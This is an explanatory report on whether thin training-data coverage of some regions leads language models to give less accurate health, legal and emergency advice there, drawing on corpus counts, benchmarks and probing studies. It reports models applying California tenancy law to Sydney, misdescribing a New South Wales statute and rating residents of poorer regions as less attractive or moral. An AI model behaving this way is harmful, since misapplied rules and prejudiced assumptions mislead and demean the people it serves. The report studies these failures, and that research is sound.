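# Does uneven geographic coverage in training data make AI safety advice worse for some regions?

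## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text, which cover the world unevenly and contain far more about the United States than about Chad. People in many countries now ask these programs practical questions, some of them serious. Safety advice means an answer about health, law or an emergency that, if wrong, could lead to injury or the loss of a right. The question is whether such advice is less accurate or less usable for people in places that the training text covers thinly.

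In late 2024, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, asked language models about a tenant in Los Angeles whose lease had ended and whose landlord still had the deposit after 45 days. The model correctly answered that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return the money, although it cited the wrong subsection of the Civil Code. If a tenant in Sydney described the same problem without naming the city and got the same reply, it would give a deadline that does not apply there. New South Wales requires landlords to lodge the deposit with a state body, so the tenant might pursue the wrong party under the wrong statute.

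### How a model comes to know a local rule

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. When the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The procedure repeats this over trillions of words, and the model learns facts through these adjustments. A model trained on hundreds of pages about Californian tenancies will complete a sentence about the deadline for returning a deposit with "21 days" because each of those pages adjusted the numbers in the same direction. A rule that appears in a single government PDF changes them much less, and models learn rarely mentioned facts less well. Recall is answering a factual question from what the model learned in training, without looking anything up.

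A model that has learned little about a place will usually still give an answer. It can always produce a likely continuation of the text, and if it never learned the local rule, that continuation may be another place's rule or an invented one.

Next, in post-training, developers give the model example conversations, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and tells people to see a doctor. Post-training probably adds little knowledge of local law, but it does affect whether the model asks where the user lives or guesses. A model's default place is the country or legal system it assumes when the user names none. A model could pick up an American default from American example conversations even if its original training text were perfectly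 balanced across regions.

Retrieval means giving the model outside text, from a web search or a supplied document, before it answers. This can make up for weak recall, because the model only has to read the rule, but someone must have put the rule online, the search must find it, and the text must come from the right place. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on seven Gemini models, using the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. It measured guideline adherence, the share of answers that match the medical guidance in force for the patient's region. Web search raised adherence on the international cases, and the correct regional edition raised it much further. With the wrong region's edition, every model scored lower than it did with no document.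 Search can also reintroduce the original imbalance, because the results may include American pages that compete with the local ones.

### From missing text to harm

The worry about uneven training data combines four claims: there is little text about a place, so the model encodes little information about it, so it gives worse advice to people there, and some of them come to harm as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

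Coverage is how much text in a source or training set is about a place or comes from it. A region is underrepresented if its share of the text is small relative to its population. Researchers can establish this by counting, but the count doesn't show what a model has learned about the region. A model might learn more from one clear page of official guidance than from a thousand travel blogs. A country can also have plenty of text about its politics and wildlife but almost none about its tenancy law.

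Weak knowledge of a place need not lead to bad advice either, because much safety advice is the same everywhere. Pressing on a bleeding wound is right in Lagos and in Los Angeles. Of the 354 US topic summaries that Bergamaschi and colleagues used, 82 had a paired international edition covering topics where regional recommendations differ. For many other topics, an American answer would do for a British patient. The overlap is likely smaller for a country with endemic malaria and few scanners, but we can't tell how much smaller from their material, which relies heavily on guidelines from the UK, Europe, Oceania and the US.

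Inferring a gap in the training text from poor advice about a place is just as risky. The advice may be poor because of the model's post-training, because the model fails to use a local fact it has learned, or because the law there is hard for anyone to find. Showing that the training text is the cause takes an experiment that changes the text or one that rules out the other causes.

Wrong advice causes harm only if someone acts on it and nobody catches the mistake. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) scored thousands of real health conversations, but they call their scores measures of risk because they never observed what happened to anyone's health. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved treatment plans, but there was no statistically significant drop in treatment failure after 14 days. The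 effects of worse treatment plans may also be hard to detect in patients' outcomes.

### Three ways local advice fails

**The model lacks the local fact.** *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) compared how reliably models could name the clinical guideline documents of different countries and organisations. No model got above 60% for any of them. Most did relatively well on guidelines from the World Health Organization, but four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero on those from ESNM, a much smaller international body. The maker's home country also seems to matter, since GPT-5 beat the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most regions and organisations, but not for mainland China.

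In a legal example from Curran and colleagues, a defendant in Sydney is thinking of fleeing before the final court date. The model cited section 176 of a real New South Wales statute and summarised it as a power to issue an arrest warrant, but the section lets an offender apply to the Supreme Court over misleading information used in a parole decision. In an emergency, a model might fail in the same way by confidently naming a rural hospital that does not stock snake antivenom when asked for one that does.

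**The model assumes the wrong place.** It may have learned both places' rules but apply the wrong one, as when a tenant in Sydney is given California's 21 days. Similarly, a chatbot might tell someone in Lagos to dial 911, when Nigeria's national emergency number is 112. Drug names also vary. Americans buy acetaminophen, while much of the world buys the same drug as paracetamol, so medically sound advice can still send someone to the pharmacy for a name they won't find there. Users can often fix this failure by saying where they are, but that doesn't help if the model never learned the local fact.

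A model's answer can refer to the user's local health system and still apply another country's rules. On their international cases, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models would mention NHS pathways or a 999 transfer (999 is the British ambulance number) but use criteria more typical of American practice. In one of their scenarios, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and is otherwise at low risk. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her chance of cardiovascular disease over ten years at 4.5%. US guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. The British guidance, from NICE, requires the calculation first and offers a statin routinely at 10% or above. An answer that starts her on a statin follows the American guidelines, even if it mentions her GP and quotes her QRISK3 score.

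The stakes for that patient are modest, but they would be higher if a model told a British caller to ring 999 only once an American threshold was met, or named the right New South Wales tenancy act but gave the number of days from California law. Users are also least likely to notice this kind of failure, because the local terms make the model seem to know the local rules.

### Place is not language

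A user's language doesn't reliably show which region's advice they need. A person in Nairobi may write to a chatbot in English and need Kenyan law, while a Mandarin speaker in Toronto needs the law of Ontario. Spanish is spoken in Madrid, Lima and much of Los Angeles. Models may also do worse in languages with little training text, which is a real but separate problem that affects many of the same people. If a study finds a gap between English answers about Texas and Hausa answers about northern Nigeria, the comparison can't show whether the place or the language caused it.

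Curran and colleagues handled this by choosing Los Angeles, London and Sydney, three cities whose laws are all in English. They suspected that differences would be larger where the law is in a language with less text, but accepted a narrower test to keep language from affecting the comparison. In practice, the two problems tend to occur together. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots with simulated users, draws on a South African hearing-health system whose users, including preschool teachers, parents and community health workers, wrote in isiZulu, English and Afrikaans. Such a system can fail in one language and not another, even though it should refer people to the same clinics in both.

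### Worse than what?

The regional gap is the difference in accuracy or adherence between two regions on comparable questions, in percentage points. It can compare the advice given to people in Lagos and Los Angeles, but it does not measure whether the person in Lagos would be better off not asking. That depends on whether they could turn to a doctor, a pharmacist, a relative or no one instead. In a 16-country survey by the communications firm Edelman (2026), 68% of the people who used AI to manage their health said they used it when they could not reach a professional.

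Even where a doctor is available, the doctor's advice is not necessarily much better than a model's. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave nine primary care physicians 200 written cases based on US guidance. The physicians' plans matched the guidance 50.5% of the time, and 70.0% after they had seen an AI recommendation. The model that wrote those recommendations, Gemini 3 Flash with web search and several drafts merged into one, scored 79.7% on a larger set of 3,200 similar cases. On this measure, a model could score ten percentage points lower for patients outside the US and still follow guidelines more often than the unaided doctors did. But the comparison favours the model, because more than half of the 200 cases lay outside routine primary care, and doctors tend to write short, prioritised notes while a model lists everything.

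It would also be wrong to assume that any advice is better than none. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had between December 2022 and February 2026. A judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated between 20.6% (Nigeria) and 26.3% (Pakistan) of each country's conversations as high-risk. These rates don't directly measure either a gap with the United States or whether ChatGPT helped its users overall, because the study has no American conversations scored the same way and no record of what the users would have done without ChatGPT. A chatbot could help people on balance even where its advice is much worse than elsewhere, or harm people equally in every region.

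### How many people ask

The worldwide totals come from OpenAI. In January 2026, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* reported the company's figure of 40 million people a day. Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice*, covering the same report, added that roughly 200 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users ask about health in a given week.

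Surveys suggest that people outside rich countries do this too. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 16 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, in February and March 2026. On average, 35% used AI to manage their health or make health decisions, with national figures ranging from 19% to 65%. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a share of 34% in the United States in June. Pew asked about eight specific uses, so its figure is only loosely comparable with Edelman's average.

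People in several poorer countries are more willing to accept health information from AI than people in most rich ones. CUNY SPH's *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (2026) describes an August and September 2025 survey of 31,000 adults. More than 75% in China, India, Pakistan and Indonesia said they would be likely to accept such information, compared with fewer than half in Canada, the UK, France, Australia and Japan. People who would accept it may not ask for it, however. Neither this survey nor Edelman's reached the poorest countries, such as Malawi or Mozambique, and both ran online.

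The best evidence on actual conversations comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users who donated them. Health made up 7.1% of conversations in India, 6.7% in Nigeria, 11.6% in Brazil and 5.4% in Pakistan, and 60% of the users had asked about it at least once. The users do paid piecework online and two thirds are men, so these shares don't represent their countries as a whole. The donated histories also leave out people who encounter AI through WhatsApp, which health systems in low- and middle-income countries increasingly use to deliver screening and coaching, according to *SIM-UT*.

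Older and narrower figures add a little. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* reports a web survey of 12,886 people in 21 Arab countries in May 2024. It found that 26.4% used chatbots, but 40% of respondents had ties to healthcare. Research on Africa is especially scarce. *Access before literacy* describes a review of studies on AI and health information that included only one from an African country, which sampled Nigerian university students.

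Legal questions are harder still to count. The surveys of legal chatbot use that Curran and colleagues cite come from Czechia, the UK and California. Usage reports do not help much because OpenAI's standard categories group legal clarifications with celebrity trivia, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out in a companion study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026).

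## Counts of what the web, Wikipedia and training sets say about each region

Web pages don't carry a label naming the country they are about, so researchers infer the place from one of four signs: a geotag (map coordinates attached to the text), the country code at the end of the web address, the location of the server that stores the page, or the place names in the text. The choice of sign greatly affects the counts. The United States dominates one of the counts below and looks underrepresented in another, although both draw on the same web archive.

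### Geotags

Wikipedia is the easiest source to count because its editors attach coordinates to many articles about places and events, such as towns, parks and battles. It is also a standard part of training data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) mapped the geotagged articles in 44 language editions as of November 2012. About half of them fell inside a circle around Western and Central Europe. Africa had 2.6% of the articles but 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land. The European articles averaged 419 words, compared with 455 elsewhere, so article counts slightly overstate Europe's lead in text.

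In 2018 the Oxford Internet Institute counted the Wikipedia articles about each country and found that Africa had 15% as many as Europe. Africa had almost twice Europe's population, so it had less than a tenth as many articles per person. Antarctica had more articles than most African countries. People outside Africa wrote much of Wikipedia's content about the continent. In 2014 people in all of Africa made slightly fewer edits than people in the Netherlands. The 2012 and 2018 counts use different regions, so they don't show a trend, and both are older than any chatbot in use today.

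Geotags also miss much of what matters for safety advice, such as articles about Nigerian tenancy law or the treatment of cholera, which have no single location. A few editors can distort the count, too. Swahili Wikipedia once had surprisingly many articles about places in Turkey because editors had written short entries on them in bulk.

### Country domains

Most countries have their own ending for web addresses, such as .ke for Kenya. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) used these endings to sort 16.65 billion words by country. The words came from pages dated 2014 to 2017 in Common Crawl, a free web archive that developers use to build many training sets. For comparison, Dunn and Adams also collected 4.14 billion words of geotagged Twitter posts from around 10,000 cities.

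| Region | Share of world population | Share of web words, by country domain | Share of Twitter words, by geotag |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, without southern Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |

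The web column undercounts North America because Americans mostly register .com addresses. The method has to exclude these, since anyone in the world can use them. As a result, North America appears to have about as little coverage per person as sub-Saharan Africa. Estonians, by contrast, use their own .ee, and the corpus contains about twice as much Estonian (1.7% of the words) as Italian (0.8%). The method also leaves out countries whose codes became popular for reasons unrelated to the country, such as Anguilla (.ai) and Tuvalu (.tv).

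Across countries, the web and Twitter totals have almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia fall short of their population share in both, though China's block on Twitter explains much of East Asia's low Twitter figure.

A far larger count, from September 2026, has the same problem. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to locate all 30.9 billion pages of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training sets built from Common Crawl. Even with other clues from the web address, such as a path beginning with /uk/, they could locate only 25.6% of the pages. The largest group they found was English pages linked to Britain, at 1.33 billion, ahead of English pages linked to the United States. This ranking probably reflects the web addresses that Britons and Americans choose more than the actual make-up of the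 web.

They also compared a sample of their labels with the server's location and with the region declared in the page's code. Of the labels they were most confident in, 21.9% matched the server's country and 41.4% matched the declared region. The label, server and declared region all agreed for only 9.1%.

Some of the regional differences are probably too large for these errors to explain. Oceania had 719 million English pages. Middle Africa, a United Nations region that includes Cameroon, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had 20.5 million, although more than four times as many people live there. Middle Africa's other main languages added 1.6 million. The collection held 546 pages of Chichewa from Malawi, a country of over 20 million people where it is the most widely spoken language. It held 3.0 million pages of Bosnian from Bosnia, which has about 3 million people. Malawians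 also publish in English, so the collection has more from Malawi than the 546 Chichewa pages.

A high page count can include many poor pages. Al Ghussin and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 combinations of language and country, and in a third of them more than half the pages came from a single website. In 83 combinations, all the pages came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a farm of machine-translated pages. A model would probably learn little about a place from such pages.

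State media supply much of the text in some small languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the same two training sets for news from state media, which range from the BBC to outlets under direct government control. These outlets produced 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian, compared with 0.2% in Chinese. A news report may mention a new health rule, but it is much less useful than the text of the rule.

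### Server locations

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a set of 365 million English pages filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up the server locations for 175,000 randomly chosen C4 web addresses. The United States had 51.3% of them. India's count was 3.4% of the US count, the Philippines' 0.1%, Pakistan's 0.06% and Nigeria's 0.03%.

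The sample contains about 89,800 American pages, and Nigeria's figure of 0.03% of that is about 27 pages. The same calculation gives roughly 3,050 pages for India, 90 for the Philippines and 54 for Pakistan. Chance visibly affects numbers this small, so another sample of the same size might easily have contained 17 Nigerian pages, or 37, though either would still be tiny compared with the American count.

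The United States also has more English speakers than Nigeria, so a fairer comparison counts pages per English speaker. If the sample is typical, about 187 million of C4's pages are on American servers and about 56,000 are on Nigerian ones. Dodge and colleagues say only that countries such as Nigeria have "many tens of millions" of English speakers. Assuming round figures of 50 million English speakers in Nigeria and 300 million in the United States, C4 has about six American pages for every ten English speakers and one Nigerian page for every 900. This adjustment reduces the gap from more than 3,300 to one to roughly 550 to one. If Nigeria has 100 million English speakers, the gap is about 1,100 to one.

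These counts go by server location, however, which is weak evidence of who wrote a page or what it is about. A Lagos newspaper that rents space in a Virginia data centre counts as American. Many sites also keep copies around the world so that visitors can load the nearest one. The Nigerian figure therefore depends on the price and reliability of hosting in Nigeria as well as on how much Nigerians write. The 27 pages show that C4 took hardly anything from servers in Nigeria, but C4 may contain many times more text about Nigeria, which this method can't detect.

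### Place names

Looking for place names in the text avoids some of these problems. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites with English text in Common Crawl and used a program to find the places they name. It linked 63.2% of the sites to at least one country, whereas country domains would have covered 10.4%. The researchers checked 200 pages by hand and found that, among sites with an identified country, about 79% came from the one they mentioned most. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most common countries, but India came third, ahead of Canada and Australia, and South Africa was in the top ten.

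Place names are often ambiguous. In the database used in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17.1% of 51,249 names belong to more than one place. Programs tend to choose the most famous one. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of San Jose in the Philippine province of Batangas, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 misidentified because San Jose in California is much more common in text. A counting program that makes this mistake counts a page about the Philippines as one about the United States.

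Retraining a place-finding program can greatly change how many places it finds in a country. For *Leave no Place Behind* (2023), researchers retrained two such programs on humanitarian documents and ran the old and new versions on 6,733 reports. One retrained program found far fewer places in the United States, and matches for Trinidad and Tobago rose from 92 to 191. Nobody had marked the correct places in these reports, so the new counts may also contain errors.

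Counting only country names removes most of the ambiguity. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) counted them in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, an open training set. More populous countries appeared more often, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation with population was 0.39 for the web words that Dunn and Adams placed by domain. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but country names seem to follow population at least as well as domains do. However, a country's name also appears in foreign news and trade statistics, which are of little use to someone there who needs a doctor.

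Wealth predicts some of these counts better than population does. *Dataset Geography* (2021) examined the places named in collections that researchers use to train and test language programs. In WikiANN, analyzed in 48 languages, national income accounted for 57.5% of the variation between countries and population for 38.7%. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a similar link in the captions of five large image collections, where a country's share of mentions had an average correlation of 0.78 with its share of world GDP. The United States came first in four of the collections and Iceland, with about 400,000 people, came first in the fifth, so caption counts may partly reflect where people like to take photographs.

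Street addresses and map coordinates are more exact than place names, and they matter for questions such as where the nearest clinic is. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for them in 119,700 Common Crawl pages from 2019, 2021 and 2024, and the researchers reviewed its answers by hand. They found an address or coordinates on 18.7% of pages, with little difference between English and other languages, but did not sort the addresses by country. Many of the coordinates came from Google Maps links, so the web probably has fewer for countries such as China and Iran, where people mostly use other maps.

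### Purpose-built datasets

Besides the open web, developers use smaller datasets built for a particular task, such as translation or answering questions. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 of these from papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. For 39 of 197 countries, it found no explicitly linked dataset, and 121 countries had ten or fewer. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of all links. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough datasets to judge, institutions abroad had made most of the datasets.

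Part of the gap comes from poor labelling. Only 18.2% of the datasets gave explicit evidence of a country. When Nwatu and colleagues also accepted indirect evidence, such as a dialect that people speak in one country, the number of countries with no linked datasets fell from 39 to 29. In a separate manual search that included sources outside the archive, they found datasets explicitly linked to 192 countries. An older audit of text, speech and video by Longpre and colleagues, which *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites, put South America's share at less than 0.2% on average.

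Spelling is another clue to where text comes from. For *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted them in six training corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia. American forms made up 73% to 87% of the spelling matches and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary matches. In 21 public post-training datasets, the American share was 76% overall and 87% in a group used to train models to prefer safer answers.

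This fits the suspicion that models learn to assume a US setting partly in post-training, but it is weak evidence. Filipinos also use American spelling, so a page with "color" in it may describe Philippine law. British spelling is just as uninformative, since it is standard in India, Nigeria and Australia.

### Guidelines, statutes and official advice

Most of these counts don't separate clinical guidelines and statutes from football reports and product pages. In C4, web addresses can be used to identify some of the official text. Dodge and colleagues found that a significant portion of the corpus came from .gov sites, which belong to American public bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose health advice is written for Americans.

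Their figures also allow a comparison between similar institutions. US military sites (.mil) supplied 33.9 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), while sites of the British armed forces and Ministry of Defence (.mod.uk) supplied 1.2 million. The US total is 28 times the British one, though the US population is about five times as large. The American forces are much larger, and military pages are not health advice. But these addresses identify the publisher wherever the server is, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the Nigerian figure.

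Style is a poor guide to whether medical text is American, because a question can look international in style and still have an answer that depends on American practice. In their audit of test sets, Nayeem and Rafiei also counted American conventions of spelling, dates, times and units in 11 collections of questions. MedQA, whose English questions come from American medical licensing exams, had the lowest American share, at 62.4%, or 44.3% when spelling was excluded. The share is probably low because American medicine uses metric units, as medicine does elsewhere.

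### From open collections to commercial models

All of these counts describe collections that outsiders can inspect, which do not include the training data of the leading commercial models. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) complained in *What's In My Big Data?* that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers still usually keep the detailed composition private, including which collections they used and how they processed them. Counts of Wikipedia or Common Crawl are therefore proxies for what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini learned from. Sub-Saharan Africa has little coverage whether counted by geotag, domain or server, so it probably has little in the private data too, but there is no similar reason to expect an exact ratio, such as the 550 to one for Nigeria, to hold there.

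Before training, developers also discard pages that look poorly written. These filters affect some regions more than others, though the difference is small compared with the gaps in the raw text. Lucy and colleagues applied DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model to websites in their English collection. The rules removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 30% from South Asian ones, compared with 26% for North America and Northern Europe.

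A region's share of distinct pages can differ a good deal from its share of the text a model trains on, because some documents appear more than once. Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of the documents in The Pile were duplicates, which they attributed to its makers deliberately including some sources several times.

Finally, publishers can stop web crawlers from copying their sites. Among the English state-media pages that Li and colleagues found, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last jump, from late 2024, mainly to independent broadcasters that began blocking crawlers. A company that bought a licence from one of those broadcasters would have local reporting that the open collections lack, and the counts would not include it.

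## Tests of what models know about different places

Counting web pages doesn't show what a model learned from them, so researchers also test models directly. In most of these tests, they ask a model factual questions about many countries and compare the scores. In a few, they examine the numbers a model computes internally when it processes a place name. In the question tests, models recall less about African countries than about the United States. The internal tests are harder to interpret. Two studies of other abilities found no clear link between a country's wealth and how well models perform on it.

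### Statistics about countries

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so researchers can ask models the same questions about different countries. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) uses 11 of these statistics, including population, unemployment, maternal mortality and access to electricity. It tests each of 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on 2,225 questions. Newer models have since replaced all 20.

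They measured the error of each answer as the difference between the model's number (a) and the World Bank's (b), divided by the larger of the two:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

If a country has 400 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births and a model answers 300, the error is the difference (100) divided by the larger number (400), or 0.25. If the model answers 4,000, the error is 3,600/4,000, or 0.9. The error is 0 for a perfect answer and can't exceed 1, so the same average can include errors on populations in the millions and errors on percentages.

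The average error was about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa (0.461) as for North America (0.316). It was 0.480 for low-income countries and 0.346 for high-income ones. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and for nearly all models the gap was far larger than random groupings of countries produced. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and the 15 with the highest were all poor.

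Some of this gap may come from the questions. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that answers "100%" for France is right even if it has learned nothing about France. The same guess would be badly wrong for Chad. Small numbers are also easier to miss by a large proportion. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics that contributed most to the regional gaps.

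A lack of text can't fully explain the gap either, because the World Bank's tables cover every country and many of the models probably trained on them. Moayeri and colleagues suspect uneven training data but leave the cause open. The American unemployment rate may appear in thousands of news stories in the training data, while Chad's appears mainly in a table. When one of the models could search the web, the gap between income groups almost disappeared, so that model probably lacked the figures rather than the ability to report them.

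The models also cited the World Bank in 650 answers. Those answers had an average error of 0.465 and were no more accurate than the others, so the citation does not indicate that the number is right.

### News events

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests models on notable events from 2015 to April 2025, which are closer to everyday knowledge than a statistic such as a country's renewable energy ratio. The researchers collected news reports cited on the Wikipedia pages that list each year's events in 22 countries and in the world as a whole. They then had a model, DeepSeek-V3, turn the reports into questions and answers. This produced 23,446 questions, of which 17,370 are in English and 6,076 are translations of the English ones.

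Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the questions in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

Models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on questions about 12 of the 22 countries than on questions about the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many of the questions concern events that happened after some of the models finished training, but this explains only part of the difference. On questions about events before 2023, the gap was still at least 20 points for nine countries, and the largest was 40. GPT-4.1 had the best overall score but still showed large regional gaps.

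The scores for some countries are based on few questions. The set has 3,228 English questions about the United States, 144 about the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 59 about Papua New Guinea. Only 31 of the Congolese questions concern events before 2023. A different 31 could easily have changed the country's score by ten points, but that is much too little to produce a gap of 40.

Almeida and colleagues found that models' accuracy on events before 2023 followed a country's GDP much more closely than its population. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.73 between accuracy and GDP and 0.15 between accuracy and population. Some of the counts of training text show the same pattern. In WorldBench, however, a country's GDP correlated only weakly with its error (−0.19), so the strength of the link depends on which countries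 and facts a test covers.

These comparisons used English questions for every country, so the language of the question can't have caused the gap. Almeida and colleagues then repeated the test with translated questions. In 10 of the 16 countries where the main language is not English, the average score changed by less than three points. It fell sharply for questions in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). DeepSeek-V3 wrote the translations and graded the answers, so its weakness in these two languages may account for part of the fall.

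### Lists of facts

More recently, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with several correct answers, such as which films won a given award between two dates. The questions came from Wikipedia tables. Each score combines how much of the correct list the model produced with how many of its items were right. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, at 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with it.

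The models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about South America, North America and Europe. This pattern held across all model families and sizes. When the researchers gave nine of the models the relevant Wikipedia page, their scores rose by 34 to 65 points, which suggests that the models could write the lists but could not recall what belonged in them.

The overall score does not show the regional gap because the United States alone accounts for 78% of the questions. Only about 285 questions, or 3.2%, concern Africa. A model's accuracy on these could fall from 30% to zero and lower its overall score by less than one point, which a developer who watched only that score would probably not notice.

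The African questions also come mostly from South Africa and Egypt, two of the continent's largest economies, which supply 240 of them. Nigeria has three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has none. Models may do even worse on countries with less coverage, but ListQA has too few questions about them to tell. Brazil supplies about two thirds of the South American questions, so the continent's high score may not hold for Bolivia or Paraguay.

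Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran caution against treating the regional differences as a pure measure of knowledge. All the questions are in English, while much of what people write about a region may be in other languages. The tables also differ between regions. If the Brazilian tables cover famous footballers and the Indonesian ones cover minor television awards, models will score higher on Brazil largely because its topics are better known. WorldBench avoids this problem by asking the same questions about every country, and it also found high errors for sub-Saharan Africa.

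### Ratings of places

A model can get a country's exact statistics wrong and still rank countries in roughly the right order. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models a location's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places. They asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density and infant mortality, then compared the order of the ratings with real data. The best rank correlations were 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.89 for average temperature. Models of that period therefore had a good rough idea of which places are poor, crowded or hot. However, an address includes the country's name, which alone is a strong clue to infant mortality.

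They also asked the models to rate residents' attractiveness, morality and intelligence. A fair model would give every place the same rating, answer at random or decline. Instead, the ratings tended to be lower for places with lower infant survival, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70. The models consistently rated people in Africa as less attractive than people in Europe.

Manvi and colleagues compared models using a bias score, which is the product of three numbers: the rank correlation between the ratings and a measure such as infant survival, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and the square of the share of questions the model answered. A model that gives every place a 5.0 scores zero because its ratings don't vary. A model that refuses most questions also scores close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo scored much lower than Gemini Pro.

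This problem differs from weak recall because a model could have accurate information about disease in Malawi and still make a prejudiced assumption about the Malawian who is asking. The ratings don't show whether such assumptions affect advice, since people asking how to treat a fever don't ask the model to rate a town's morality.

### Reading locations from a model's activations

Answers are an imperfect guide to what a model has stored, because it may fail to use a fact that it has learned. Researchers therefore also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small model that they train to read a property, such as latitude, from these numbers. The usual method has three steps:

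1. Give the language model a place name, such as "Ouagadougou", and record the activations in one of its layers at the end of the name. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this yields 4,096 numbers, x₁ to x₄₀₉₆.
2. Repeat this for thousands of places with known coordinates, and fit a linear map: latitude ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆. The fitting procedure looks for weights (w) that make the errors small, with a penalty for very large weights. Longitude gets its own set of weights.
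3. Apply the same weights to places that played no part in the fitting, and compare the predictions with the true coordinates.

The result is usually an R² value. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average latitude every time, and a negative value means it does worse.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark started the current debate in 2023 by applying this method to Llama 2. They used 39,585 places around the world, and their probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. They described the decoded places and dates as "the basic ingredients of a world model", meaning something more coherent than a large collection of statistics about words.

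In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) objects that word statistics would produce much of the same result. He reran the test with static word vectors, an older technology that gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For names with several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Neither kind of vector involves processing the name in context.

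| What the probe reads | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
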